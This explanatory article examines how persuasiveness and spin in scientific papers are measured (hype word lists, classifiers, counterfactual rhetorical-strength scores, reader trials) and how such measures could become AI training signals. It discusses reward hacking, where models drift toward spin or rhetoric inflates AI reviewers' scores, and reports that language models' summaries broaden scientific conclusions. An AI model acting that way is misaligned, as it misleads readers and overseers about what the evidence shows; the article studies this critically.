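# Measuring persuasiveness in scientific writing and using it to train AI systems

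## What persuasion means in scientific writing, and what a training signal is

Persuasiveness in scientific writing is the degree to which a paper, an abstract or a grant proposal brings readers to accept what it claims. Those readers include the reviewers who advise journals and conferences on what to publish, funders, other scientists and, through press coverage, the public. Researchers measure persuasiveness by scoring the language, asking readers how convincing they found a text, testing whether it changed their beliefs, or counting later citations. Developers can also train language models, the AI systems that generate text, to write whatever scores highest on one of these measures. Whether the resulting papers are better or only more persuasive depends largely on what the measure captured.

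### Persuading, informing and manipulating

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines it by its result, as any change in attitudes that follows from a communication. Under the first definition, a paper that convinces nobody still contains persuasion. The first definition suits scientific writing better because it separates what an author was trying to do from whether it worked.

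A writer who informs wants readers to understand the evidence and lets them decide. A writer who explains wants readers to see how or why something works, which doesn't require believing it. A physicist, for example, can explain a theory she thinks is false. Both informing and explaining may change readers' beliefs as a side effect.

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, without giving them reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people able to deliberate. They count deception as a kind of manipulation but exclude coercion because it forcibly restricts people's choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes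 that manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, observes that some accounts reduce it to trickery and others to pressure, and that each covers only some of the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that even ordinary examples are open to dispute.

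### One trial, two abstracts

An invented drug trial shows how fine the line can be in a paper. Researchers randomly assign 300 adults with chronic back pain to a new drug or a placebo and name one main outcome in advance: pain after 12 weeks, on a 100-point scale. Pain falls in both groups, but by 2.1 points more in the drug group. The p-value is 0.23, which means that a useless drug would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 23 of 100 such trials. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. The researchers also measure six secondary outcomes, and one of them, self-rated sleep, favours the drug with a p-value of 0.03. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six independent tests of a useless drug would yield at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

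A cautious abstract might read:

> We compared drug X with placebo in 300 adults with chronic back pain. After 12 weeks, pain on a 100-point scale had fallen by 2.1 points more with drug X than with placebo (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 5.5, p = 0.23). One of six secondary outcomes, self-rated sleep, favoured drug X (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). The trial does not show that drug X relieves chronic back pain.

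And a spun one:

> Chronic back pain robs people of their sleep. In this rigorous randomised trial of 300 adults, the novel drug X significantly improved sleep (p = 0.03), and pain also fell over 12 weeks. Drug X is a promising new option for people living with chronic back pain.

Every number in the second abstract is correct, but the abstract omits that pain was the main outcome, that the placebo group improved almost as much, and that five other secondary outcomes showed no benefit. This is spin, which is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. It differs from fabrication, which is a factual claim that the available evidence does not contain. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a framework for detecting exaggeration in papers, uses "overstatement" for wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's evidence supports. It assesses whether claims are proportionate to the evidence,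 rather than whether they are true or false. "Promising new option" is a fair example, because nobody could prove the phrase false, yet the trial gives it very little support.

### Whether papers should persuade

In *Using rhetorical appeals to credibility, logic, and emotions to increase your persuasiveness*, Varpio (2018) treats persuasion as part of research. She argues that scientific answers are proposals a community accepts until a better one comes along, so researchers have to convince the community, sometimes against the view of respected colleagues. She borrows three appeals from Aristotle: ethos (the author's credibility), logos (the reasoning) and pathos (the reader's emotions). In her view, much of an author's credibility comes from sound methods, and good reasoning also needs signposts that readers can follow. But she also recommends some techniques that add no evidence, such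 as writing "our residents" instead of "residents" to create fellow feeling with medical readers. She warns against overdoing emotion because expert readers will notice the exaggeration and recoil. This warning is about what works, so it doesn't rule out exaggeration that readers fail to notice.

Corneille, Havemann and colleagues (2023), in *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles*, focus on exaggeration that readers miss. They list 22 devices that can inflate a study's importance or hide its weaknesses, in four groups: misdescribing earlier research, overselling, smoke screens, and misuse of authority. The spun abstract contains at least three of them, including unearned adjectives ("rigorous", "novel"), selective reporting and silence about limitations. The list comes from their reflections on papers they had written, read or reviewed, so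 it gives no estimate of how well each device works. They don't want papers to be dull, and they accept eye-catching titles that reflect the content. They mention one journal, *ACS Catalysis*, that screens submissions for words such as "outstanding" and "unprecedented". Screening for words would not detect a missing main outcome.

Blastland, Spiegelhalter and colleagues went further in *Nature* in 2020, where the first of their five rules for communicating evidence is to inform, not persuade. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the other four as giving a balanced account without false balance, disclosing uncertainties, stating the quality of the evidence, and correcting likely misconceptions in advance.

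Kerr and colleagues then tested the five rules together. They rewrote persuasive official texts to follow the rules and showed British adults either the original or the balanced version. For COVID-19 vaccines (1,959 people across the two versions), readers trusted the two texts about equally. For a new nuclear power plant (1,034 people), they trusted the balanced text slightly more, rating it 4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was concentrated among readers who were neutral or hostile to nuclear power beforehand. Yet readers of the persuasive nuclear text expressed more support for building the plant, even though they trusted the text less. The researchers had not measured support for the plant beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it or the balanced text may have lowered it.

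These were public information texts for lay readers, whereas a research paper must defend a conclusion drawn from its own data. The dispute also seems narrower than the slogans suggest. Kerr and colleagues allow that a text could supply all the recommended information and still argue openly for one option. The cautious abstract does roughly this, since it takes a position on what the trial shows and prints the numbers a reader would need to disagree. That seems the right standard for a paper. By it, Varpio's "our residents" is harmless where the full results would support the same conclusion, and the spun abstract fails however restrained its appeals to emotion are.

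### Arguments and cues

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model offers an explanation for why a text with a weak case can still convince. In this model, attitudes can change by a central route, where people think through the arguments, or by a peripheral route, where they rely on a simple cue such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. People lean towards the central route when they are both motivated and able to scrutinise the message. The attitudes they form that way last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better.

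*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment in which 145 undergraduates listened to a recorded case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Half believed the change might come the next year, and half believed it was ten years away. The recording gave either strong arguments, with statistics, or weak ones based on opinion and anecdote. The experimenters attributed it either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Argument quality had more effect on the students who expected to face the exam, while the source had a significant effect only on those who did not.

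The same experiment shows that the two routes can be hard to separate in people's ratings. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 for weak arguments. That gap was wider than the one between the Princeton commission and the high-school class (6.8 against 5.7). A spoken argument about exams differs from a clinical paper, but the model fits the trial well enough. A statistician refereeing it will probably look for the main outcome, while a doctor skimming thirty abstracts may remember the words "randomised", "significantly" and "promising".

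### Four senses of "persuasive"

"Persuasive" can refer to a text's wording, readers' impressions of it, the change in readers' beliefs, or the attention the work later attracts. The two abstracts may rank differently depending on which of these is measured. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Sense | Measure | Cautious abstract | Spun abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rhetorical strength, 1 to 10 | 2 | 8 |
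| Impressions | Specialists' rating of how convincing the text is, 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Changed beliefs | Lay readers' belief that drug X relieves pain, 0 to 100, after reading minus before | −20 | +10 |
| Later attention | Citations after five years | 15 | 40 |

Rhetorical strength is how assertive, broad and important a text makes its claims sound, with the underlying results held fixed. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) holds the results fixed because bold language may simply reflect strong results. Here both abstracts describe the same trial, so the gap between 2 and 8 comes entirely from the writing and the choice of what to mention. Specialists may still find the bolder text less convincing because they notice what it omits.

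Belief shift needs more care than it first appears to. A reader who starts at 50 and ends at 30 has moved by −20, so in the table the cautious abstract changes minds more than the spun one does, and in the direction that the trial supports. Scored on the claim that drug X works, it looks like a failure. Scored on its own claim, that the trial does not show relief, it wins easily. A belief-shift figure therefore means little until someone says which claim it refers to. (Researchers have compared spun and unspun abstracts on real readers in a randomised trial.)

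In a sample of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues found that visionary framing predicted attention, measured by citations and media coverage, even after they controlled for peer-review evaluations. This is a correlation in one field, and some citations are critical of the paper they cite.

Two large experiments outside scientific writing give further reason not to infer effects from wording. Bruns and colleagues added seven common persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and loaded language, to true and false statements about climate change, then showed the statements to 5,121 people in five European countries. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mostly with the true statements. Akbulut and colleagues ran AI conversations and control conditions with 10,101 participants. They found that how often the AI model used manipulative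 cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### How a measure becomes a training signal

A training signal is the number or preference that determines which outputs a learning system will produce more often. Suppose a developer gives a language model the full results of the back-pain trial and asks for four abstracts, which a reviewer scores 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of ten. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that govern what it writes, so that abstracts like the one that scored 9 become more probable and those like the one that scored 4 become less so. One common version compares each score with the group's average, here 6, and makes a larger adjustment the further the score is from it. The developer repeats this over thousands of papers. If spun abstracts tend to score higher, the model will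 drift towards spin even if the developer didn't intend it.

Human reviewers are too slow and expensive to score every draft, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and grade outputs automatically. The training data usually consists of pairs of texts written from the same input, with a record of which text people preferred. If the reward model gives the two texts scores r₁ and r₂, a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

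Qiu and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation uses the pairs to adjust the writing model itself, without a separate reward model. A developer can also leave the writing model unchanged, generate many drafts and keep whichever scores best, so that the measure affects the output without being used for training.

Any of the four senses of "persuasive" could supply the score, but each is a proxy for what the developer presumably wants, such as sound papers or well-informed readers. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving the goal it was meant to represent. For example, a reward for wording encourages a system to add adjectives, while a reward for belief in drug X encourages it to leave out the main outcome. Citations take years to arrive, so developers would probably train the system on a reward model's forecast of citations, which adds a second proxy.

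The same thing can happen without training. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) applies the term to AI reviewers, language models that read a paper and return a review and scores. In its experiments, a model rewrites whole manuscripts to make their existing claims sound more assertive or more measured, under instructions to keep the science accurate. If the rewrite leaves the methods and results unchanged, any rise in the score is due to presentation.

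Some of that response may be deserved, because a rewrite can make a paper clearer and reviewers should reward clarity. To distinguish this from reward hacking, we need a second measurement that was not used in the reward. For the back-pain trial, we could ask readers of each abstract whether drug X reduced pain more than the placebo did, and count how many answer correctly.

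## Scoring the language of a paper

The easiest way to measure persuasiveness is to score the text itself, without using readers. A program can do this for millions of abstracts, or for every draft a model writes during training. Most of these scores look for hype, which is promotional language that exaggerates the novelty, importance or promise of research. They all share a weakness, because strong results can justify bold language that the scores would count as hype.

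### Counting promotional words

Fraser and Martin (2009) presented an early scoring method in *Marketing data*. They listed adjectives they had noticed more and more often in the scientific literature and gave each a weight, with 3 for "critical" or "crucial" and 1 for "important". They called the weights arbitrary.

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, built a list more systematically. In 901,717 abstracts of applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020, they found 1,888 adjective forms that had become significantly more or less common. They judged that 139 of these served as hype, including "novel", "robust", "rigorous" and "unprecedented". Roughly, they counted a word as hype if deleting it or replacing it with a neutral word would not change the information in the sentence. Later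 studies mostly reuse this list and score a text by dividing the number of listed words by the text's length.

The count separates the two back-pain abstracts, but only because of three adjectives. The spun abstract scores 6.5% because three of its 46 words ("rigorous", "novel" and "promising") are on the list, while the cautious one scores zero. Deleting those three words would lower the spun abstract's score to zero without making it more honest. The list also includes "significant", so an honest report of "no significant difference in pain" would count as hype. A writing model rewarded for a low count would only have to learn to avoid the listed words.

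Hype has grown a great deal by this measure. In the NIH abstracts, 130 of the 139 adjectives became more common, and the share of abstracts with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, applied the same list to 112,916 abstracts and found that hype adjectives per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6 over the same period. Counts per abstract overstate the change if abstracts are getting longer, and Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found that they are. Their own score, which corrects for length, still rose in all 23 fields they examined, across 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They also cite a 2015 study by Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, who found that positive words became more common in 25 million biomedical abstracts published between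 1974 and 2014.

The upward trend therefore seems secure, but its size is less certain. The NIH list excluded adjectives whose use had stayed level, which probably makes the growth in promotional vocabulary as a whole look faster than it was.

### Detectors that take in the sentence

Words on the list are often used without hype. "Essential" can promote a study, but in "essential fatty acid" it is part of a technical term. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) gives rules for telling these uses apart. Annotators check whether the adjective expresses a positive judgement, whether it is hyperbolic, and whether the sentence would lose information without it. They also look for an intensifier ("truly novel"), for other hype words joined to it, and, in doubtful cases, at the tone of the whole sentence.

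Three annotators applied the rules to 550 sentences from NIH abstracts, 50 for each of 11 adjectives used to claim novelty. They disagreed on 119 sentences, settled most by discussion and discarded 13. In the remaining 537, they marked "innovative" as hype in 82% of its uses, but "novel" in 36%. This matters for the trend above because "novel" had the largest absolute increase of any hype adjective in the NIH data.

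Batalo and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the labelled sentences. The best, a small language model called BERT, labelled 86.1% of unseen sentences correctly. A researcher who had not read the rules got 82.4% right, and answering "hype" every time would have scored 73.1%. The test set held only about 108 sentences, so BERT labelled just four more correctly than the researcher did. Under the rules, "groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" count as hype almost automatically, so a classifier can get many answers right by recognising the word.

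Other detectors score how certain the language sounds. "X causes cancer" is a much stronger claim than "X might cause cancer", though neither contains promotional adjectives. A classifier by Pei and Jurgens (2021) rates how certain each sentence sounds, and researchers can average its ratings over an abstract. A sentence can be hedged and still contain hype, as in "Drug X may be a groundbreaking treatment."

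### Rating pairs of rewrites

People find it easier to say which of two texts is more persuasive than to score either one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, built the Persuasive-Pairs dataset on this principle. They took short texts from news, clickbait, online arguments, charity appeals and US presidential debates, and had language models rewrite each one to sound more or less persuasive. Three annotators then chose the more persuasive text in each of 2,697 pairs and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive.

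Each annotator's answer becomes a number from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and a pair's score is the average of these numbers. If two annotators find the rewrite heavily more persuasive and the third finds it moderately so, the rewrite leads by (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.67. An average near zero can mean either that the texts hardly differ or that the annotators disagree. Agreement between annotators was fair, at 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Pauli and colleagues also trained a model to predict the scores. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Comparing only the lengths of the two texts gave a correlation of 0.388.

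A model like this could serve directly as a reward model, but it only predicts how persuasive a text sounds. Pauli and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or check the rewrites for invented content, and they warn that a model asked to be more persuasive may fabricate. None of the source texts were scientific papers, so nobody knows yet how well the scores would carry over to an abstract.

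### Holding the results fixed

A score based only on a paper's text can't show whether the results justify the language. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin was revolutionary, yet an abstract that said so would have scored as hype on a word list and under their own rules. If one machine-learning method halves the error rate on ten tasks and another reduces it by 0.3% on one task, stronger language is justified in the first paper, but a detector can't take that into account. Even rating paired rewrites shows only which version is worded more strongly, not how strong a claim the results support.

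Qiu and colleagues tried to remove this confusion in a December 2025 study of submissions to ICLR. Their idea is to compare an abstract with other abstracts that someone could have written about the same results. If the real one is bolder than most of the alternatives, the boldness comes from the writing.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first extracts the methods, experiments and results from the full paper and drops the surrounding narrative. A language model then writes 30 new abstracts from that material, each under a different persona. One persona is a mid-career academic who hedges because of harsh past peer reviews, one is an overly cautious statistician, and others imitate well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract must be within 15 words of the original abstract's length, so that an abstract can't do better in the comparison just by being longer.

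Next, the researchers measured how bold each persona is by comparing every pair of personas on 20 papers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, saw only the two abstracts of each paper and had to pick the one that made the stronger, more sensationalised claim. Thirty personas form 435 pairs, which makes 8,700 comparisons.

The wins and losses go into the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use to predict preferences. Here it gives each persona a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

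P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so 30 and 10 would give the same answer. The strengths can also be used to predict results across the whole panel. If a persona C has strength 0.5, B should beat C in 1/1.5 = 67% of comparisons, and A should beat C in 3/3.5 = 86%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Qiu and colleagues report the natural logarithm of each strength, so 3 becomes 1.1 and 1 becomes 0. The formula, written in terms of these logarithms, is the one given earlier for reward models.

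The last step places the real abstract on the scale. The judge compares it once with each of the 30 persona abstracts, and the model's estimate is the strength that best explains the results. If all 30 personas had strength 1, an abstract that won 15 comparisons would also have strength 1, and one that won 29 would have strength 29, because 29/(29 + 1) is its rate of winning. An abstract that won all 30 would have no finite estimate, because a higher strength would always explain the wins better.

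To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues add a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any comparison. Their prior is a bell curve, so extreme scores need more evidence. The final estimate is the score that best balances the wins and losses against the prior. If the curve were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, for example, 30 wins would give a score of 2.4, or a strength of about 11, and 29 wins would give 2.1, or about 8.5. The order is the same as before, but both scores are now finite.

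Qiu and colleagues used 254,550 comparisons to score 8,485 submissions from 2017 to 2025. The scores ranged from −4.74 to 4.53 and formed roughly a bell curve. For contrast, they also gave a model each abstract with the extracted methods and results and asked it to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10. Those ratings clustered around 2 and 3, so they barely distinguished one paper from another.

Two checks suggest that the scale is consistent. When the researchers randomly split the 30 personas into two groups of 15 and scored the papers with each group, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89 over 1,000 splits. They also recruited 42 people with computer-science degrees, who judged 69 of the comparisons under the same instructions as the model. The majority's choice matched the model's in 88.4% of these comparisons, and strengths calculated from the human choices had a rank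 correlation of 0.92 with the model's. However, only 24 of the 69 comparisons involved a real abstract.

These checks show that different personas give similar answers and that people recognise the same boldness as GPT-4o. They can't show that the method has fully separated style from substance. All the personas write from the same extraction, so if it leaves out an important result, every comparison abstract will leave it out too. The extraction also comes from the authors' own account. In the back-pain example, the method should catch the spun abstract if the results section reports the pain outcome, because most of the personas would mention it and sound more modest. If the authors had dropped that outcome from the whole paper, the personas would know nothing of it. (Checking claims against a paper's evidence is a separate approach, with problems of its own.)

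A low score is not a mark of quality either. The most cautious persona was the academic scarred by harsh reviews, and writing up a major result in that voice would undersell it. As a training signal, the score would make more sense as a limit on boldness than as a quantity to minimize. Thirty rewrites and thirty comparisons per draft would take a lot of compute, but just eight random personas gave scores that correlated above 0.89 with the full panel's.

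### Rising hype and AI assistance

Average rhetorical strength at ICLR fell slightly from 2018 to 2022, then rose sharply after 2023, once AI writing assistants had come into wide use. To see whether the two were connected, Qiu and colleagues sorted 2,000 submissions from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score. They then used a statistical method from Liang and colleagues (2024) to estimate how much of each group's text a language model wrote. The estimate rose fairly steadily from 9.0% in the lowest-scoring group to 20.9% in the highest-scoring.

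The method doesn't seem to mistake bold prose for AI prose, because for abstracts from 2017 to 2023 its estimate of AI-written text stayed below 1% in every group, including the boldest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance largely drove the increase, but that goes further than their data. Researchers who like bold claims may also be quicker to use AI, and even in the boldest group the method attributes only about a fifth of the text to a model. AI assistance very likely contributed to the increase, but it is still unclear how much of it AI explains.

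Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern with cruder tools. The use of hype words grew faster from 2023 onwards. In the four fields they compared (computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics), the quarter of papers with the most AI-typical vocabulary contained about 30% more hype than the quarter with the least. Part of this difference comes from the measures themselves, since "groundbreaking" is on both the list of AI-typical words and the list of hype words.

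Better evidence that models strengthen claims comes from comparing what they write with the text they were given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries stretched conclusions in any of three ways: dropping the limits on whom a conclusion applies to, moving it from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One paper reported that a diabetes drug at two specific doses beat placebo over 26 weeks in young people already on certain treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

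Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Summaries by the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them draw broad conclusions more often. ChatGPT-4o went from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

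Human summarisers did much better. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The digest is written by specialists for specialists, so university press officers might not have done as well.

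These figures come from models that date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Peters and Chin-Yee also measured departure from the original text without checking whether the broader claim was justified, and some changes they counted are mild, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". Still, a summary that broadens a conclusion without saying so goes beyond what its user asked for. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may cause this broadening, if raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers to hedged ones, but they didn't test this.

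Pauli and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. When they asked models for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning persuasion, it usually sounded less persuasive than the original. But their originals were propaganda, clickbait and campaign speech, which leave more room for toning down than an already restrained scientific abstract. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can replace loaded words with neutral ones while still stretching a finding about 300 patients into a statement about everyone. Setting also mattered in Pauli and colleagues' study, where LLaMA 3 wrote much more persuasive paraphrases when told that it was a tabloid journalist than when told that it worked for a scientific magazine.

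### Funding, citations and cause

Grant applications that use more promotional language tend to be funded more often. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the 139-word list to 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. The set included rejected applications, which earlier studies usually lacked. The median application contained one promotional word per hundred. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's publications, citations, grant record, age and gender, among other things. For an application with a 15% chance of funding, that would mean a chance of about 20%. Applications to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation from one research university showed a similar pattern. *Use of Promotional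 Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), by several of the same researchers, reports odds more than 50% higher in a set of over 11,000 biomedical applications.

Peng and colleagues think the promotional words partly reflect real merit. Applications with more promotional words scored higher on a novelty index, which measures how unusual the combinations of journals in the reference list are. But novelty on this index did not predict funding in the same data, so it doesn't explain the link between promotional words and funding.

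They also report that promotional language predicts the later "citation impact" of funded work. They measured this indirectly, using the impact factors of the journals that published the work, because recent papers had not had time to collect citations. A journal's impact factor is based on how often other papers cite its articles on average. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for papers from grants with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for papers from grants with 2%.

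Qiu and colleagues used actual citation counts. After controlling for review scores, subfield and year, they found that a paper one point higher on their scale had on average about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. One extra point in the average review score was associated with about 89 more citations. Rhetorical strength was almost uncorrelated with review scores (rank correlation −0.015). Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper while the wider audience often stops at the abstract.

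The 24-citation difference between bold and cautious papers could arise even if wording had no effect on citations. Suppose 100 papers on a popular problem will get 60 citations each however they are written, and 100 on a niche problem will get 20 each. Authors working on the popular problem feel entitled to make big claims, so 80 of those papers are bold, compared with 20 of the niche ones. The bold papers then average (80 × 60 + 20 × 20)/100 = 52 citations and the cautious ones (20 × 60 + 80 × 20)/100 = 28. The difference of 24 comes entirely from which problem the papers address.

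Controls help only to the extent that they capture the relevant differences between papers. Review scores reflect a few referees' opinions of a paper's soundness and novelty. They are a poor guide to how many people work on the problem, how famous the authors are, or how hard they promote their work. Controlling for subfields as broad as "optimization" or "reinforcement learning" still leaves most of the variation in these factors.

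For the same reason, the link with citations can't confirm that the score measures only style. A score that accidentally reflected some of a paper's importance would predict citations too. This objection also applies to Qiu and colleagues' argument that their score is better because it predicts attention more consistently than promotional words, certainty or direct ratings of overclaiming do. Papers with higher direct ratings of overclaiming tended to have fewer citations, although the model that produced those ratings had been given the methods and results.

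Peng and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wording. They replaced promotional words in each application with randomly chosen neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique", and changed nothing else. Replacing every promotional word made the text measurably less positive in 88% of the National Science Foundation applications and 92% of the NIH ones. The new wording caused that drop, but a language model trained to label sentiment measured it, and no reviewer saw either version. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, as when "revolutionary" became "different". Peng and colleagues call for direct causal tests, which would mean giving different readers different versions of the same text.

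## Measuring what a text does to human readers

Experiments like those Peng and colleagues call for are the standard way to test whether wording changes minds. Researchers randomly assign each reader one version of a text, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start, and a large difference in their answers afterwards almost certainly comes from the text. This avoids the problem with the citation data, where the boldest papers may also have been on the most popular topics.

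### Belief shift against a control group

The simplest experiments question readers once, after they have read. Others question them beforehand as well, which gives each reader's belief shift. A raw shift also includes everything else that changes an answer the second time round, such as second thoughts, careless clicking or a guess at what the experimenter hopes to hear. Researchers can estimate this part with a control group, which answers the same questions but reads something irrelevant in between. If B₁ and A₁ are the average ratings before and after reading the text, and B₀ and A₀ are the control group's averages, then

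effect of the text = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀)

For the back-pain trial, suppose experimenters ask lay readers how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that drug X relieves pain noticeably. With invented numbers:

| Group reads | Before | After | Shift | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spun abstract | 50 | 60 | +10 | +7 |
| Cautious abstract | 50 | 30 | −20 | −23 |
| Unrelated abstract (control) | 50 | 53 | +3 | |

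The spun and cautious abstracts differ by 30 points with or without the correction, because the correction subtracts the control group's shift from both. An experiment that only compares two versions therefore doesn't need a control group, and most of the experiments below don't have one.

Random assignment also makes the "before" ratings optional, since the groups should start with about the same average. The "before" ratings mainly serve to reduce noise. If the "before" and "after" ratings each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, the shifts have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 25 and ρ = 0.8, that is 15.8. For 100 readers per group, the standard error of the spun abstract's 7-point effect is then 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 if the experimenters use only the "after" ratings. The effect would be clear with the "before" ratings but only just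 significant without them. When ρ is below 0.5, though, subtracting the "before" rating adds noise.

Asking readers for their opinion beforehand can also distort the results. People who have just answered "50" may stick to it to seem consistent, or work out what the study is about. Some researchers avoid the problem by inventing a drug, since nobody has an opinion of it yet.

Experimenters can also ask readers for a decision, such as whether to license the drug. A decision is closer to what matters, but it is usually hypothetical. To find out whether an effect lasts, experimenters have to question the same people again later, including the control group. If the spun abstract's effect was 7 points on the day and 3 points a month later, 43% of it remained. But some people won't come back, and if those who were convinced are more likely to return than the others, the later figure will be too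 high. The experiments below all questioned people only once, so it is unknown whether their effects lasted.

### Spin in abstracts and news stories

Few researchers have tested how spin affects readers' interpretation. A 2017 systematic review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, covered 35 reports, and only two of them examined this. One was the SPIIN trial, which Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014).

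They selected published cancer trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant but whose abstracts had a spun conclusion, and rewrote those abstracts without the spin. Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half in the original version and half in the rewritten one. These were experienced readers: authors of trial reports, trial investigators, and reviewers of French national grants. They did not know the hypothesis. The main question was whether the treatment would benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average answers:

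| Question, 0 to 10 | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

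The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or fairly large. Even with spin, the average clinician leaned against the treatment. (The paper's abstract prints the interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and doesn't fit the p-value. The upper limit is almost certainly −0.05, which would centre the interval on −0.59.)

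The clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the trial as less rigorous but the treatment as more beneficial. Training an AI system on these ratings would therefore discourage spin if it rewarded perceived rigour, but encourage spin if it rewarded belief in the treatment. These clinicians were also more interested in reading the full article, which is mildly reassuring because the article might correct their impression, but the study didn't test whether they would read it.

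In a larger trial, *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) randomised 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read abstracts with or without overstated conclusions. The overstatement did not significantly change how the physicians judged the treatment's effect, and those who read it rated the conclusion as less valid, by 0.97 points (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.36). Shinohara and colleagues say this result depends on the abstract reporting the main outcome distinctly. Many of the SPIIN abstracts may not have done so, since the types of spin in that trial included incomplete reporting of the main outcome and failing to say which outcome was the main one. Hiding a result may therefore influence readers more than overstating it, although the two trials also differed in their readers and their subject.

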